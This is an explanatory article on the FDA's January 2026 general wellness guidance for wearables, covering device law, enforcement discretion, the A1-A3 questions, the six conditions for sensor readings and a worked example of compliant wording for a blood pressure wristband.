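# The FDA's January 2026 General Wellness Guidance for Wearables

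## What the guidance is and the law behind it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Since 2016 it has also had a final policy on related products that people buy to stay well, such as fitness trackers, sleep apps and exercise equipment. The current version, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), is dated January 6, 2026 and replaced the September 2019 version. It keeps the basic framework but changes the policy on wearables that use sensors on the skin to estimate quantities such as blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation. Under certain conditions, makers may now show those estimates without going to the FDA first.

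One example in the 2026 guidance is a wristband that assesses activity and recovery and displays hours slept, sleep quality, pulse rate and blood pressure. The FDA counts such a band as a low-risk wellness product if its blood pressure values are validated, meaning backed by evidence such as the maker's own tests. This is a change from six months earlier, when the agency warned the company WHOOP that a blood pressure feature made its band a medical device. The band in the example loses its wellness status if any claim about it implies medical or clinical use.

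The band in the FDA's example measures pulse and blood pressure with an optical sensor, using a technique called photoplethysmography. The sensor shines light into the skin and records how much comes back. Blood absorbs light, and each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the vessels under the skin, so the returning light dips once per beat. Counting the dips gives the pulse rate. Measuring oxygen saturation requires two colors of light, usually red and infrared, because oxygen-rich blood absorbs them in a different proportion from oxygen-poor blood. A cuff measures blood pressure by squeezing the artery with a known pressure. The band applies no such pressure, and the returning light doesn't measure blood pressure directly, so software estimates it, in the same units as a cuff, from the shape and timing of the wave. The software typically uses a model that its developers fitted to readings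 from ordinary cuffs, and some products also need a cuff reading from the wearer as a starting point.

### What makes a product a device

Whether the FDA has any say over that figure depends first on the legal meaning of "device". Congress defined the word in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the definition now stands in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*. A device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article, parts and accessories included, that passes at least one of three tests:

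- an official US compendium (the Pharmacopeia or the National Formulary) lists it;
- its intended use is to diagnose disease or other conditions, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease;
- its intended use is to affect the structure or any function of the body.

The article must also achieve its main purpose without chemical action in or on the body and without being metabolized, which keeps drugs out of the category.

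The diagnosis and treatment test usually determines whether a wearable that only takes readings is a device, because a sensor that measures the pulse does not change it. That test depends on the product's purpose, which the FDA judges from the maker's statements, the product's design and how the maker sells it. A wristband sold to detect hypertension is therefore a device, but one with identical sensors and software may not be if it is sold to show how poor sleep affects the next day's training.

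Blood pressure is a difficult case because doctors diagnose hypertension from the same number in the same units. A regulator could reasonably hold that anyone who displays it intends a diagnosis, whatever the packaging says. The 2026 guidance leaves that legal question open. The FDA says its device center will not examine whether a low-risk wellness product is a device under the Act or, if it is, whether it follows the rules for devices. A maker covered by the policy therefore gets no ruling that its band is not a device. The FDA's examples reflect this, since they describe the software in a music app, an exercise log and a food diary as "not a device function" but say only that the blood pressure band meets the two factors of the wellness policy.

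### The software that Congress took out

Some wellness software has a firmer legal position because Congress removed it from the definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 13, 2016 added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under section 520(o)(1)(B), a software function is not a device if its purpose is "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is also unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention or treatment of a disease or condition.

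The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) explains how the agency interprets these words. The exclusion applies to a software function regardless of platform, so a calorie counter is outside the device definition on a phone, a watch or a website. Hardware with the same wellness purpose is not excluded. It is still a device if it otherwise meets the definition, and the FDA then applies its wellness policy to it.

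A single claim shows the effect. An app that plays music to help people "manage stress" is software for a healthy lifestyle, mentions no disease and so falls outside the law's definition. Now suppose a company sells a wristband that pulses gently against the skin and makes the same claim. The band's purpose is plausibly to affect a function of the body, which would make it a device, and the exclusion cannot help because the band is hardware. The FDA simply chooses to leave it alone. A blood pressure wristband has the same difficulty with its sensor, whatever the standing of the app that comes with it. (Congress dealt with products that mix device and non-device functions in section 520(o)(2), and the FDA has separate guidance on them.)

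Mentioning a disease changes the position of software too. The FDA accepts certain claims that tie a healthy lifestyle to a chronic illness, for instance that an app tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety". In the agency's reading such a claim relates to mitigating or preventing disease, so the app loses the exclusion and depends on the FDA's forbearance, like the wristband. In the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), analysts working for Congress set out the combinations, all for low-risk products:

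| Intended use | Software | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| General health or a healthy lifestyle, unrelated to disease | Outside the definition of a device | Enforcement discretion |
| Healthy lifestyle that may reduce the risk or impact of a chronic disease | Enforcement discretion | Enforcement discretion |

The table slightly oversimplifies how hardware is treated. The FDA noted in 2019 that many hardware wellness functions do not meet the definition of a device, so their makers do not need the agency's enforcement discretion.

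The cells differ in how much security they give a company. Only Congress can repeal the exclusion, but the FDA can resume regulating a software function if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and follows a set procedure. The exclusion does not cover software risky enough for the strictest class of device. The Cures Act also requires the FDA to report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded software. In July 2026, the agency asked the public for evidence on patient safety for its next report, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026).

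### Enforcement discretion and the routes it replaces

Enforcement discretion is a decision not to enforce rules that may well apply. The FDA's web page for software developers, *Is the Software Function Intended For Maintaining or Encouraging a Healthy Lifestyle?*, explains that the term means the agency does not intend to enforce the Act's requirements "at this time". Because of those last three words, a maker should not read the policy as an exemption. Congress also specified in section 520(o) that nothing in that section limits the FDA's authority to exercise such discretion over devices.

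The policy covers what the FDA calls general wellness products, which are intended only for general wellness use and pose a low risk to users and other people. For these products, the FDA does not intend to check compliance with any of the usual duties of a device maker. These include registering the business and listing the product, notifying the agency before sale, following device labeling rules, running the required manufacturing quality system, and reporting to the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The agency therefore gives up both review before sale and much of its usual means of learning about problems afterward.

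A product that falls outside the policy, or whose maker wants to make medical claims, generally must go through one of three FDA reviews before it can be sold, unless the agency has exempted that type of device. Which review applies depends on the device's risk class (I to III) and on whether a comparable device is already on sale.

The most common route to market is the 510(k) submission, named after a section of the Act. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, and the FDA grants "clearance". Ordinary automatic blood pressure cuffs come to market this way. The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device with no such predecessor can file a De Novo request. Granting the request creates a new device type, and later companies can cite the first device in their own 510(k) submissions.

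Premarket approval is the most demanding route and applies to class III devices. The maker must provide scientific evidence, usually from clinical studies, that gives reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective. The approval covers only that applicant. FindLaw's *Health & Fitness Medical Products* explains that a competitor with its own version of the device must, with limited exceptions, repeat the whole process. Advertisers and journalists often call the outcomes of all three routes "FDA approved", but the term is accurate only for premarket approval. A wellness product under enforcement discretion has gone through none of these routes.

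Device status also affects which agency is responsible for a product. A product that is legally a device generally falls outside the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority over consumer products. The FDA may consult the Commission about which agency should oversee a given wellness product.

### How the policy reached its present form

The FDA published a draft of the policy on January 20, 2015 and the first final version on July 29, 2016, according to slides from an FDA town hall held after the latest revision. The first final version (FDA, 2016) already included the two kinds of wellness use in the table above, one about general health and the other about lifestyle and chronic disease. The Cures Act followed less than five months later, and in 2019 the FDA revised the guidance to match it. The agency made modest edits, such as retitling the section of examples to acknowledge that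 some of the products in it are not devices. It classed these edits as "Level 2", its category for existing practices and minor changes. It had published the interpretation of the statute behind them as a draft in December 2017 and considered comments on it.

The FDA issued the 2026 revision without first publishing a draft. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*, reported that the agency made the update without public input, and the law firm Ropes & Gray adds that it gave no prior notice. Under the FDA's procedures, as summarized in Eurofins' *Regulatory must reads*, Level 1 guidance includes significant changes in interpretation and generally goes through a draft and public comment, while Level 2 changes can take effect immediately. The agency can skip prior comment on a Level 1 document if it decides that comment is not feasible or appropriate.

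In its town hall slides, the FDA calls the revision a clarification. The Congressional Research Service writes that it "clarifies and somewhat expands" the range of products that may qualify, and Ropes & Gray call the expansion significant. Ropes & Gray's description fits blood pressure better, because the FDA changed its position there within six months, moving from a warning letter to a favorable example.

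Dr. Cutler, a California physician, objected to the lack of public comment. In MDLinx's *FDA signals softer stance on health devices*, Cutler argued that the FDA may have left many of the effects on public health unaddressed as a result. Rene Quashie of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body whose members include wearables companies, was less concerned. In Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market*, Quashie said the agency had been talking often with health technology companies and advocacy groups. But private conversations leave no public record of objections and answers, so Quashie's reply only partly addresses Cutler's point. Anyone can still comment on the final text, though the FDA warns that it may not act on comments until it next revises the document.

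The guidance has little legal force. Its opening page states that it represents the FDA's current thinking, creates no rights for any person and "is not binding on FDA or the public". A company may take another approach if that approach satisfies the statute and regulations, and the FDA cannot penalize a company merely for departing from the guidance; it must show that the company broke the law. A company that follows the guidance still has no right to be exempt from enforcement. The FDA could withdraw the policy, or decide that a particular band falls outside it, and the device rules in the Act would then apply. The new passage on sensors is also permissive, stating only that the FDA "may consider" certain products to be general wellness products.

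As in the 2016 version, a product's inclusion under the policy does not establish that anyone has shown it to be safe or effective for its intended use. The FDA has not reviewed the wristband, so a company would be wrong to present its inclusion as FDA endorsement.

### What the commissioner said, and what the text says

Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced the revision at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, on the day the FDA released it. In a speech quoted in The Daily Upside's *Wearable Devices Dominate CES as FDA Loosens Rules*, he said the agency had allowed readings such as pulse rate and oxygen saturation in some wellness products "but not others", and that this did not always make sense from the outside.

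At the same time, Makary announced a revised guidance on clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. The guidance sets out when such software is not a device. According to Ropes & Gray, the main change is that the FDA will use enforcement discretion for software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

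Commissioner Makary made his broadest statement on television the same day. He said companies whose device or software is "simply providing information" can do that without FDA regulation, according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He said the "only stipulation" concerned claims that a product is medical grade. Asked whether such wearables are accurate, he replied that the market should decide for products without those claims.

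The written policy is narrower than Makary's account of it. By his account, a company needs nothing from the FDA to sell a band that displays blood pressure to the nearest unit, even if it has never tested the readings against a cuff or anything else, as long as it makes no claim to medical quality. That band does not qualify under the 2026 guidance, because the agency accepts its own example of a blood pressure band only with validated values. Nor does a band whose app tells the wearer that the week's readings point to hypertension. That is information too, but the FDA excludes products intended to report such values for screening or diagnosis. Makary even described the permitted products as possibly "just a screening tool", although the guidance explicitly excludes screening as a medical purpose.

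Makary's summary of the policy at a biotechnology conference on January 28 again differed from the guidance. *Makary's priorities* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes him as saying that makers of "consumer grade" products need not come to the FDA, but that the agency will want "a validated data set" for products marketed as medical grade. The phrase "consumer grade" does not appear in the guidance, in which the FDA also demands validation for wellness products that show values mimicking clinical ones. Under both accounts, a product claimed to be medical grade falls outside the policy. On everything else, a company deciding whether its feature qualifies should rely on the guidance, which contains the agency's written conditions.

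*Marty Makary resigns as Trump's FDA chief* (Perrone and Kim, 2026) reported Makary's resignation on May 12, 2026. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had been the agency's top food official, then served as acting commissioner until his resignation took effect on December 4, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). The administration has named Sara Brenner, a physician and former second-in-command at the FDA, as the next acting head. A change of commissioner does not by itself withdraw a guidance document, but it gives new people the power to withdraw it. More changes are likely because acting heads can typically serve about seven months, and ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) describes Senate confirmation of a permanent commissioner as increasingly unlikely.

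## Check the intended use and the physical risk

The FDA ends the 2026 guidance with three yes-or-no questions, labeled A1, A2 and A3. A1 and A2 are about what the product is for, and A3 is about whether it could hurt someone. A product that passes A1 goes straight to A3. One that fails A1 must pass A2 to reach A3, or it falls outside the policy. Passing A3 makes a product only "likely" to qualify, and the FDA tells the maker to check it against the rest of the guidance, which for a wearable includes the conditions on sensor readings.

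### How the FDA decides what a product is for

The answers to A1 and A2 depend on the product's intended use. *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), the text of 21 CFR 801.4, defines this as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labeling. "Objective" means that the FDA infers the intent from evidence and need not accept the company's own account of it. The evidence can be what the company and its representatives say, how they designed the product, or the circumstances in which they distribute it. Statements by people the company pays may also matter, and *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* (Hawana, 2025) advises makers to check influencers' messages for implied medical claims.

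The current wording of the intended-use rule dates from 2021. Under the older text, a maker's expressions "determined" its intent, whereas now they are one way to show it. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect* (2021) concludes that promotional claims are no longer the central evidence of intended use. The FDA says they never were, and that the new text describes what it had done for decades. Either way, careful marketing copy alone does not determine a product's intended use.

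A disclaimer is only one piece of evidence about a product's intended use, so the FDA weighs it against the rest. In the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021), the agency listed court cases that sellers had lost despite their disclaimers. One group sold cocaine substitutes labeled "incense" and "not for drug use", and a federal appeals court held that the products were drugs. In another case, a manufacturer denied that its surgeons' gloves were for medical procedures. The court pointed out that the manufacturer's only customer, the US government, bought the gloves solely for medical use. The gloves were also stored with a kind of cornstarch used only with medical gloves. A product's design can also contradict its label, as when a company labels a stent for one use but sizes it for another.

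These precedents fit a wristband imperfectly. Most involve sellers who hid an obvious purpose, while a band that displays blood pressure could plausibly have a wellness or a medical use. The FDA also accepts that claims may matter more when a product has no physiological effect, such as honey sold as a cure. A sensor that only takes readings has no effect on the body either, but what it displays is part of its design. In *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), a warning letter issued in July 2025, the FDA cited a color-coded gauge as evidence of a diagnostic purpose and found that the company's disclaimers did not outweigh the design.

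Under the regulation, a maker's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it does not advertise can also be evidence of the product's intended use. The FDA will not infer a new use solely because the maker knows that health professionals use the device that way, but this protection applies only to devices that the FDA has authorized or formally exempted from 510(k) notification. A wellness band sold under enforcement discretion usually has neither status, so its maker probably cannot rely on the protection after learning that doctors adjust medication based on the band's readings.

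The intended users also matter. The guidance accepts blood oxygen measurement for hikers, but Aneesh Deoras, an assistant director in the FDA's cardiovascular device office, said at the agency's February 2026 town hall on the guidance that measuring it in infants may not relate to a general state of health or a healthy activity. He also said that urine test strips could in principle be wellness products, but that the design and labeling of those now on sale suggest medical uses, such as finding urinary tract infections. Intended use can also change after a product is made. If a distributor resells a fitness band to clinics for tracking hypertension, the distributor must supply labeling suited to that use.

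### A1: claims about general health

To pass A1, a product must make only claims about maintaining or improving general health, without reference to any disease or condition. The FDA lists seven areas:

- weight management
- physical fitness, including recreation
- relaxation or stress management
- mental acuity
- self-esteem
- sleep management
- sexual function

The agency interprets these areas broadly. Its acceptable claims include better hand-eye coordination, greater learning capacity and an improved flow of qi "energy". A claim can name an organ, so the maker of an exercise log may say it promotes awareness that helps "maintain good cardiovascular health". A claim can also cover the consequences of a sport, such as how often and how hard a player collides with others. A headband that counts collisions would therefore pass A1, but one sold to detect concussion would not, because concussion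 is a medical condition.

The guidance gives examples of claims on both sides. Arranged in pairs, they show how little wording can separate them:

| Acceptable under A1 | Outside the category | What moves the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Manage stress | Help treat an anxiety disorder | "Treat", applied to a disorder |
| Assist with weight loss goals | Treat or diagnose obesity | "Obesity", a diagnosis, replaces a personal goal |
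| Improve concentration | Diagnose or treat autism with a computer game | "Diagnose" or "treat", applied to a named condition |
| Increase muscle size | Treat muscle atrophy | "Atrophy" turns building muscle into repairing a loss |
| Help people with impaired mobility take part in recreation | Enable amputees to walk with a prosthesis | "Enable to walk" promises to restore a lost function |

A maker cannot check its marketing copy just by searching for "treat" and "diagnose", because a claim can fall outside general wellness without using either word. The artificial leg claim does, because the product restores a function that disease or another condition has impaired. The beach wheelchair claim also concerns people with an impairment, but it is a general wellness claim because the wheelchair helps someone join an activity.

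Every intended use has to pass. A product with nine fitness claims and one claim to detect sleep apnea falls outside A1, and the apnea claim would also fail A2.

### A2: claims that name a chronic disease

Under A2, a general wellness product may be connected to a chronic disease if it promotes or tracks a healthy choice by the user, such as exercising more, that may affect the disease. The FDA's examples include an app that coaches breathing and relaxation, which may help people live well with migraine, and one that reminds users to keep out of strong sun, which may reduce the risk of skin cancer.

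A product must meet both parts of A2. First, it must be generally accepted that the lifestyle choice can play an important role in outcomes for that disease. The FDA looks for support in peer-reviewed publications or in official statements from professional bodies such as the American Heart Association. Its standard examples of such diseases are heart disease, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. The evidence must link the choice to the disease. For an A2 claim about sleep and diabetes, for example, the FDA does not ask the maker to show that its app makes anyone sleep better.

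Second, the maker must express the link as "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" the disease. The claim must be modest, but its exact grammar is presumably not critical, since the FDA's own sample claims drop the "to" from the first phrase. A product that promotes physical activity may carry the claim that exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure". Shortening that to "lowers high blood pressure" removes the uncertainty and the user's choice, and leaves a claim to treat a disease. Likewise, an app that "may help living well with anxiety" can pass, but one that "treats anxiety" fails both questions.

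For wearables, A2 conflicts with another part of the guidance. The FDA's new conditions for sensor products rule out any reference to specific diseases in labeling, advertising or the app. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* asks how a product could help people live well with a disease without mentioning it. At the town hall, Deoras answered that products in the disease-related category "do not perform non-invasive sensing of physiologic parameters". A band that estimates blood pressure would then have to qualify through A1 and could not name any disease.

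Deoras attributed this rule to the guidance, but the written text does not state it, and one of its examples may conflict with it. The FDA allows a product that tracks activity and sleep patterns to refer to the risk of type 2 diabetes. Many sleep trackers infer sleep from a motion sensor on the wrist, and it is unclear whether that counts as sensing a physiologic parameter. A cautious maker would therefore avoid naming diseases in connection with any product that has a body sensor.

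### A3: whether the product can cause harm

Under the guidance, a product with acceptable claims must also be low risk. Cooley points out that Congress put no such test in the exclusion for healthy lifestyle software. The low-risk test therefore matters most for hardware and for software with disease-related claims.

A product fails A3 if it is invasive or implanted, or if its technology may endanger users or other people unless the FDA applies specific regulatory controls. "Invasive" means that it penetrates or pierces the skin or mucous membranes. A wearable that estimates glucose with microneedles therefore fails, regardless of how shallow the needles are or what the manufacturer claims.

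The FDA's other failing examples all have claims that would pass A1:

- A laser that rejuvenates skin to improve confidence can burn skin and eyes.
- A tanning lamp exposes the user to ultraviolet radiation, which raises the risk of skin cancer.
- A neurostimulation product sold to improve memory sends electricity into the body.
- An athletic product that tests lactic acid in blood drawn from a vein pierces the skin and can transmit infection.

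The FDA's passing examples include a non-invasive wearable that shows elite athletes their lactate, using values the maker has validated. The quantity and purpose are much the same in both cases, so the different outcomes come from how each device obtains the reading.

Intended use can affect whether a product counts as invasive. The FDA considers a facial exfoliating tool non-invasive if it is meant to make the face smoother and cannot pierce the skin. But it considers the tool invasive if the maker sells it to help a drug pass through the outer layer of skin.

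### When the FDA already regulates similar products

For A3, the FDA also instructs readers to consider whether its device center "actively regulates products of the same type". Its example is the external penile rigidity device, which is used to maintain an erection during intercourse. Sexual function is on the A1 list, so a suitable claim would pass A1. But these devices can cause tissue injury and infection, so the FDA places them in class II, the middle risk class, and applies special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device. It does not consider them low risk, even though it exempts them from 510(k) notification. Products in class I, the lowest class, are not automatically low risk under the policy either.

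Taken literally, the instruction would exclude the blood pressure wristband that the FDA accepts in Example 7 of the guidance. The agency regulates noninvasive blood pressure systems under 21 CFR 870.1130, which covers devices that use a signal from the body's surface to produce a systolic, diastolic or mean pressure, according to Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026). The definition depends on what the device measures, and hypertension is not part of it. Seventeen days after the wellness guidance, the agency issued a draft on clinical testing, *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026), which describes cuffless products as generally class II under the same regulation.

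The FDA had applied the instruction this way in its 2025 warning letter to WHOOP. It quoted the identical sentence from the 2019 guidance, cited 870.1130 and concluded that estimating blood pressure was not a low-risk function. It warned that a falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office and go untreated until a stroke or heart attack. Six months later, the agency wrote in Example 7 that the technology poses no safety risk requiring specific controls. It kept the "same type" sentence and did not explain how to reconcile it with the example.

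Deoras offered a reconciliation at the town hall, saying that the FDA continues to regulate devices that measure blood pressure without breaking the skin "when they are not intended solely for a general wellness intended use". Hogan Lovells' *FDA Town Hall Sheds New Light on Updated General Wellness Policy* describes the position similarly. On this view, a fitness band and a home blood pressure monitor are different types of device because their purposes differ, even if their sensors are identical.

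Pulse oximeters are a precedent for dividing products this way. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) pointed out in *Blood Pressure Rising* that the FDA has separate product codes, its labels for kinds of device, for oximeters used in sport and aviation and for those sold for wellness. The same oximeter sold for hospital use is a class II device that needs clearance. The division is less clear for blood pressure. The draft on cuffless devices lists a single code, DXN, and the FDA told WHOOP that some products it had cleared under that code had labeling that never mentioned diagnosing hypertension.

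If purpose alone decides a product's type, as in the town hall answer, the instruction repeats A1 and A2 and adds nothing to a test of risk. That answer also doesn't explain why the penile rigidity device remains excluded despite a wellness purpose.

The examples fit better with a distinction between direct physical injury and harm from inaccurate measurements. Every product the guidance excludes under A3 can injure the body directly, for instance by burning, piercing or shocking it. The main danger from an optical sensor is a wrong number. In its exercise log example, the FDA acknowledges inaccuracy as a risk but does not treat it as a safety problem when the manufacturer makes no disease claims. Under this interpretation, the "same type" instruction would apply to regulated products that can physically injure people, and the conditions on claims and validation would address misleading measurements.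 This is an inference, and the 2025 warning letter contradicts it because the harm described there came entirely from a wrong number.

Other lawyers have mostly noted the change without resolving the conflict. Nguyen and Trigg (2026), in *The FDA Opens a Wider Door for Wellness Wearables*, describe both the instruction and the new permission, and say the permission appears to depart from the WHOOP letter. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) describes a shift from excluding certain biomarkers to analyzing claims. In a separate client alert, Covington ask whether any biomarker is still so closely tied to disease that a product measuring it can never qualify. Honigman expect companies that went through review for comparable products to be frustrated. One such company is Aktiia, whose cuffless monitor the FDA cleared for over-the-counter sale in July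 2025. The FDA did not explain the conflict when it closed the WHOOP case in June 2026. Its letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), cites only the company's changes and the updated guidance.

Example 7 is a better guide than the general instruction for a wristband that closely matches it. Deoras even said that a product with an inflatable cuff may qualify, depending on its context of use. The decision is harder for a maker whose product resembles a regulated device but matches none of the examples, because the FDA says to "consider" the resemblance without saying how much weight to give it. The agency recommends sending a formal request for feedback, called a Pre-Submission, to the review division that handles similar readings. Hogan Lovells puts the review time at 75 days and warns that the reviewers may not be the digital health staff who developed the policy.

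## Check what a sensor reading may show and say

A wearable that passes A1 and A3 must meet further conditions if it uses a sensor to estimate, infer or output physiologic readings, such as blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats). The FDA set out these conditions in a new passage on "non-invasive sensing" in the 2026 guidance. It left the three yes-or-no questions as they were in 2019, so a maker who works through only those questions will miss the new conditions.

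### What the FDA added to the 2019 text

The 2019 guidance had no general rule for sensor readings. Its closest example was Example 5, a portable product that monitors pulse rate during exercise and hiking. It mentioned blood pressure only as "high blood pressure", a disease that a healthy lifestyle may affect. The FDA dealt with other readings product by product. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) reports that the agency had said oxygen products could be wellness products, but had required clearance for blood pressure monitors and even for glucose monitors with wellness uses.

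| Subject | 2019 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for sensor readings | None specific to sensors | Six |
| Permitted displays | No list | Values, ranges, trends, baselines and summaries over time |
| Disqualifying content in sensor products | No list | Five kinds |
| Suggesting that a user see a health professional | No rule | Allowed within limits |
| Example 5 (exercise and hiking) | Pulse rate | Pulse rate and oxygen saturation |
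| New examples | – | 7 (blood pressure band), 8 (microneedle glucose sensor, which fails) and 9 (athletes' wearable) |

Honigman noticed the addition to Example 5, which is easy to miss because the other examples from 2019 are unchanged. The definition of a general wellness product, the two categories of claim and the low-risk test are also the same as in 2019.

King & Spalding's *FDA Updates General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Guidance Documents* (2026) calls the sensor passage the most significant update and asks whether WHOOP would receive the same warning letter today.

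### The six conditions

The outputs must be solely for wellness uses, and the product must meet all six conditions. Roberts and Deoras (2026), in *Refresh on General Wellness*, the slides for the FDA's February town hall, list them separately. In plain words:

1. The product is non-invasive and not implanted. A light sensor resting on the skin passes, but a needle of any length fails.
2. It involves no intervention or technology that could endanger people unless the FDA applies specific controls.
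3. Its purpose is not to diagnose, cure, mitigate, prevent or treat a disease or condition.
4. Its maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorized, cleared or approved. The maker of a blood pressure band should therefore give customers no reason to stop using a cuff.
5. Nothing it claims, does or displays prompts or guides specific clinical action or medical management. "Take it easy today" is advice about training, while "take your tablet now" is medical management.
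6. It shows no values that "mimic those used clinically" unless the maker has validated them.

The first two conditions repeat A3, and the third takes its wording from the legal definition of a device. A maker that has worked through A1 and A3 should therefore spend most of its time on the last three.

Two law firms' summaries, King & Spalding's and Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, list only five conditions, leaving out the one about technology that needs specific controls. An optical sensor alone would rarely fail that condition, but a band that also sends electrical pulses into the wrist could.

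The sixth condition depends on how the product presents its result. A reading such as 124/79 mimics a clinical value because blood pressure cuffs display their results in the same form. A "recovery score" of 71 out of 100 has no clinical counterpart, so the condition as written probably doesn't cover it, even if the software computes the score partly from estimated blood pressure. The other five conditions would still apply.

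### What the product may display

A product that meets the conditions may show values, ranges, trends, baselines or "longitudinal summaries" (summaries over a longer period). For a blood pressure band, these could be last night's estimate, the week's lowest and highest estimates, an arrow showing the direction of change, the wearer's usual level and a monthly report. The band may also relate these outputs to sleep, activity, stress, recovery or similar areas of wellness.

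It is less clear whether that wellness context is optional. On the slides, Roberts and Deoras wrote that a product may display the outputs "and may contextualize" them, which reads as two separate permissions. Hogan Lovells says the formats are permitted "when used to contextualize outputs" in relation to the wellness areas, which makes the context sound like a condition. A maker can avoid the question by putting the reading on a sleep or recovery screen. A number alone on a page titled "Blood pressure" gives less evidence of a wellness purpose.

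Two of the new examples show complete products that qualify. Example 7, the wristband for activity and recovery, measures sleep with an accelerometer (a motion sensor). It measures pulse rate and blood pressure with an optical sensor. The FDA's warning about medical claims covers every function of the band, so a careless claim about sleep could make the company lose the blood pressure feature too.

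Example 9 is a non-invasive wearable advertised to elite athletes. It tracks electrolyte balance (the level of salts such as sodium in the body), lactate (which builds up in the blood during hard exercise) and hemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood). The maker labels it for exercise and fitness only and states that it is not for diagnosing any condition. It displays "values from cleared devices or ranges from the wearable's optical sensor". The FDA requires validation for all three quantities.

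Example 7 suggests that an optical sensor may show exact values, since its blood pressure values come from one. But a company that wants to stay close to Example 9 would show hemoglobin from an optical sensor as a range. Example 7 also has no disclaimer or restricted audience, so neither appears to be a general requirement.

### Content that disqualifies a product

The FDA excludes any product whose purpose is to report physiologic values for medical or clinical ends. It then lists five kinds of content that disqualify a sensor product if they appear in its labeling, advertising, user interface or functions:

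- any mention of a particular disease or clinical condition, or of a diagnostic threshold
- an alert, alarm or prompt that tells or advises the user to take a specific medical step
- advice on treatment that is meant to shape the user's medical care
- a claim that the product is clinically accurate, clinically equivalent or of "medical or clinical grade", or that it can replace a device the FDA has authorized, cleared or approved
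- an explicit statement that the product is for diagnosing, screening for, monitoring or managing a disease or condition

Much of this overlaps with the six conditions, but it is easier to check because a reviewer can look for a diagnostic threshold on a screen without working out what the company intended. A diagnostic threshold is the value at which doctors classify a reading as a medical condition, such as 130/80 for hypertension under US cardiology guidelines.

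Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its "General Wellness" Device Framework* (2026) asks how useful these products can be if they are not allowed to tell the wearer that a reading is "high" or "low". Deoras partly answered this at the town hall a month later, saying that a notification may call a reading high but may not name a disease or state the clinical threshold.

Covington points out that a maker must validate values that look clinical but may not claim clinical accuracy, which leaves it unsure how to tell customers about the testing. At the town hall, Deoras encouraged companies to publish their validation results. The FDA is therefore unlikely to treat publication as disqualifying, and a maker can probably link to a full report of its tests. An advertisement that summarizes the same report as "clinically accurate" would make a claim the guidance does not allow. The FDA has not said how it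 would treat a plain sentence giving the average difference from a cuff, which falls between the two.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Alder sells a wristband with a feature named Morning Pressure. An optical sensor estimates the wearer's blood pressure overnight, and the app shows the result at breakfast. Alder has validated the estimates, and its marketing and design teams have drafted an app store description, the screen text and an advertisement.

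| Where | Draft | Result | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | "See how your blood pressure, sleep and training fit together." | Passes | Keep |
| App store | "Ideal if you are managing hypertension." | Fails: names a disease and offers to help manage it | "For people who want to see how their habits affect recovery." |
| App store | "Exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure." | Doubtful: acceptable under A2, but this is a sensor product | "Regular exercise is part of a healthy lifestyle." |
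| Screen | "Last night: 124/79. Your 30-day baseline: 119/76." | Passes, given validation | Keep |
| Screen | A line across the chart at 130/80, marked "Hypertension starts here" | Fails: diagnostic threshold and disease name | A shaded strip marked "Your usual range" |
| Screen | "Up after three short nights. Ask your doctor about a higher dose." | Fails: prompts clinical action and guides treatment | "Up after three short nights. An earlier bedtime may help you recover." |
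| Screen | A button marked "Send to my cardiologist for a medication review" | Fails: a function for medical management | A button marked "Share my data" |
| Advertisement | "Clinical-grade blood pressure on your wrist." | Fails: the guidance bars the phrase | "Blood pressure estimates on your wrist." |
| Advertisement | "Throw away your cuff." | Fails: offers the band as a substitute for a cleared device | Delete |
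| Advertisement | "More accurate than the monitor at your pharmacy." | Fails: compares itself with a cleared device | "Read how we tested our estimates." |
| Advertisement | "Screen yourself every night." | Fails: states a screening purpose | "See last night's estimate when you wake up." |

These results come from applying the text of the guidance, and the FDA has not reviewed any of the rewrites. Some rewrites needed more than a change of words. The line at 130/80 would still be a diagnostic threshold if Alder removed the label, so the designers had to replace it with something with no clinical meaning. The wearer's usual range is a reasonable choice. Deoras accepted notifications based on values typical for the user, and a chart built the same way should be no riskier.

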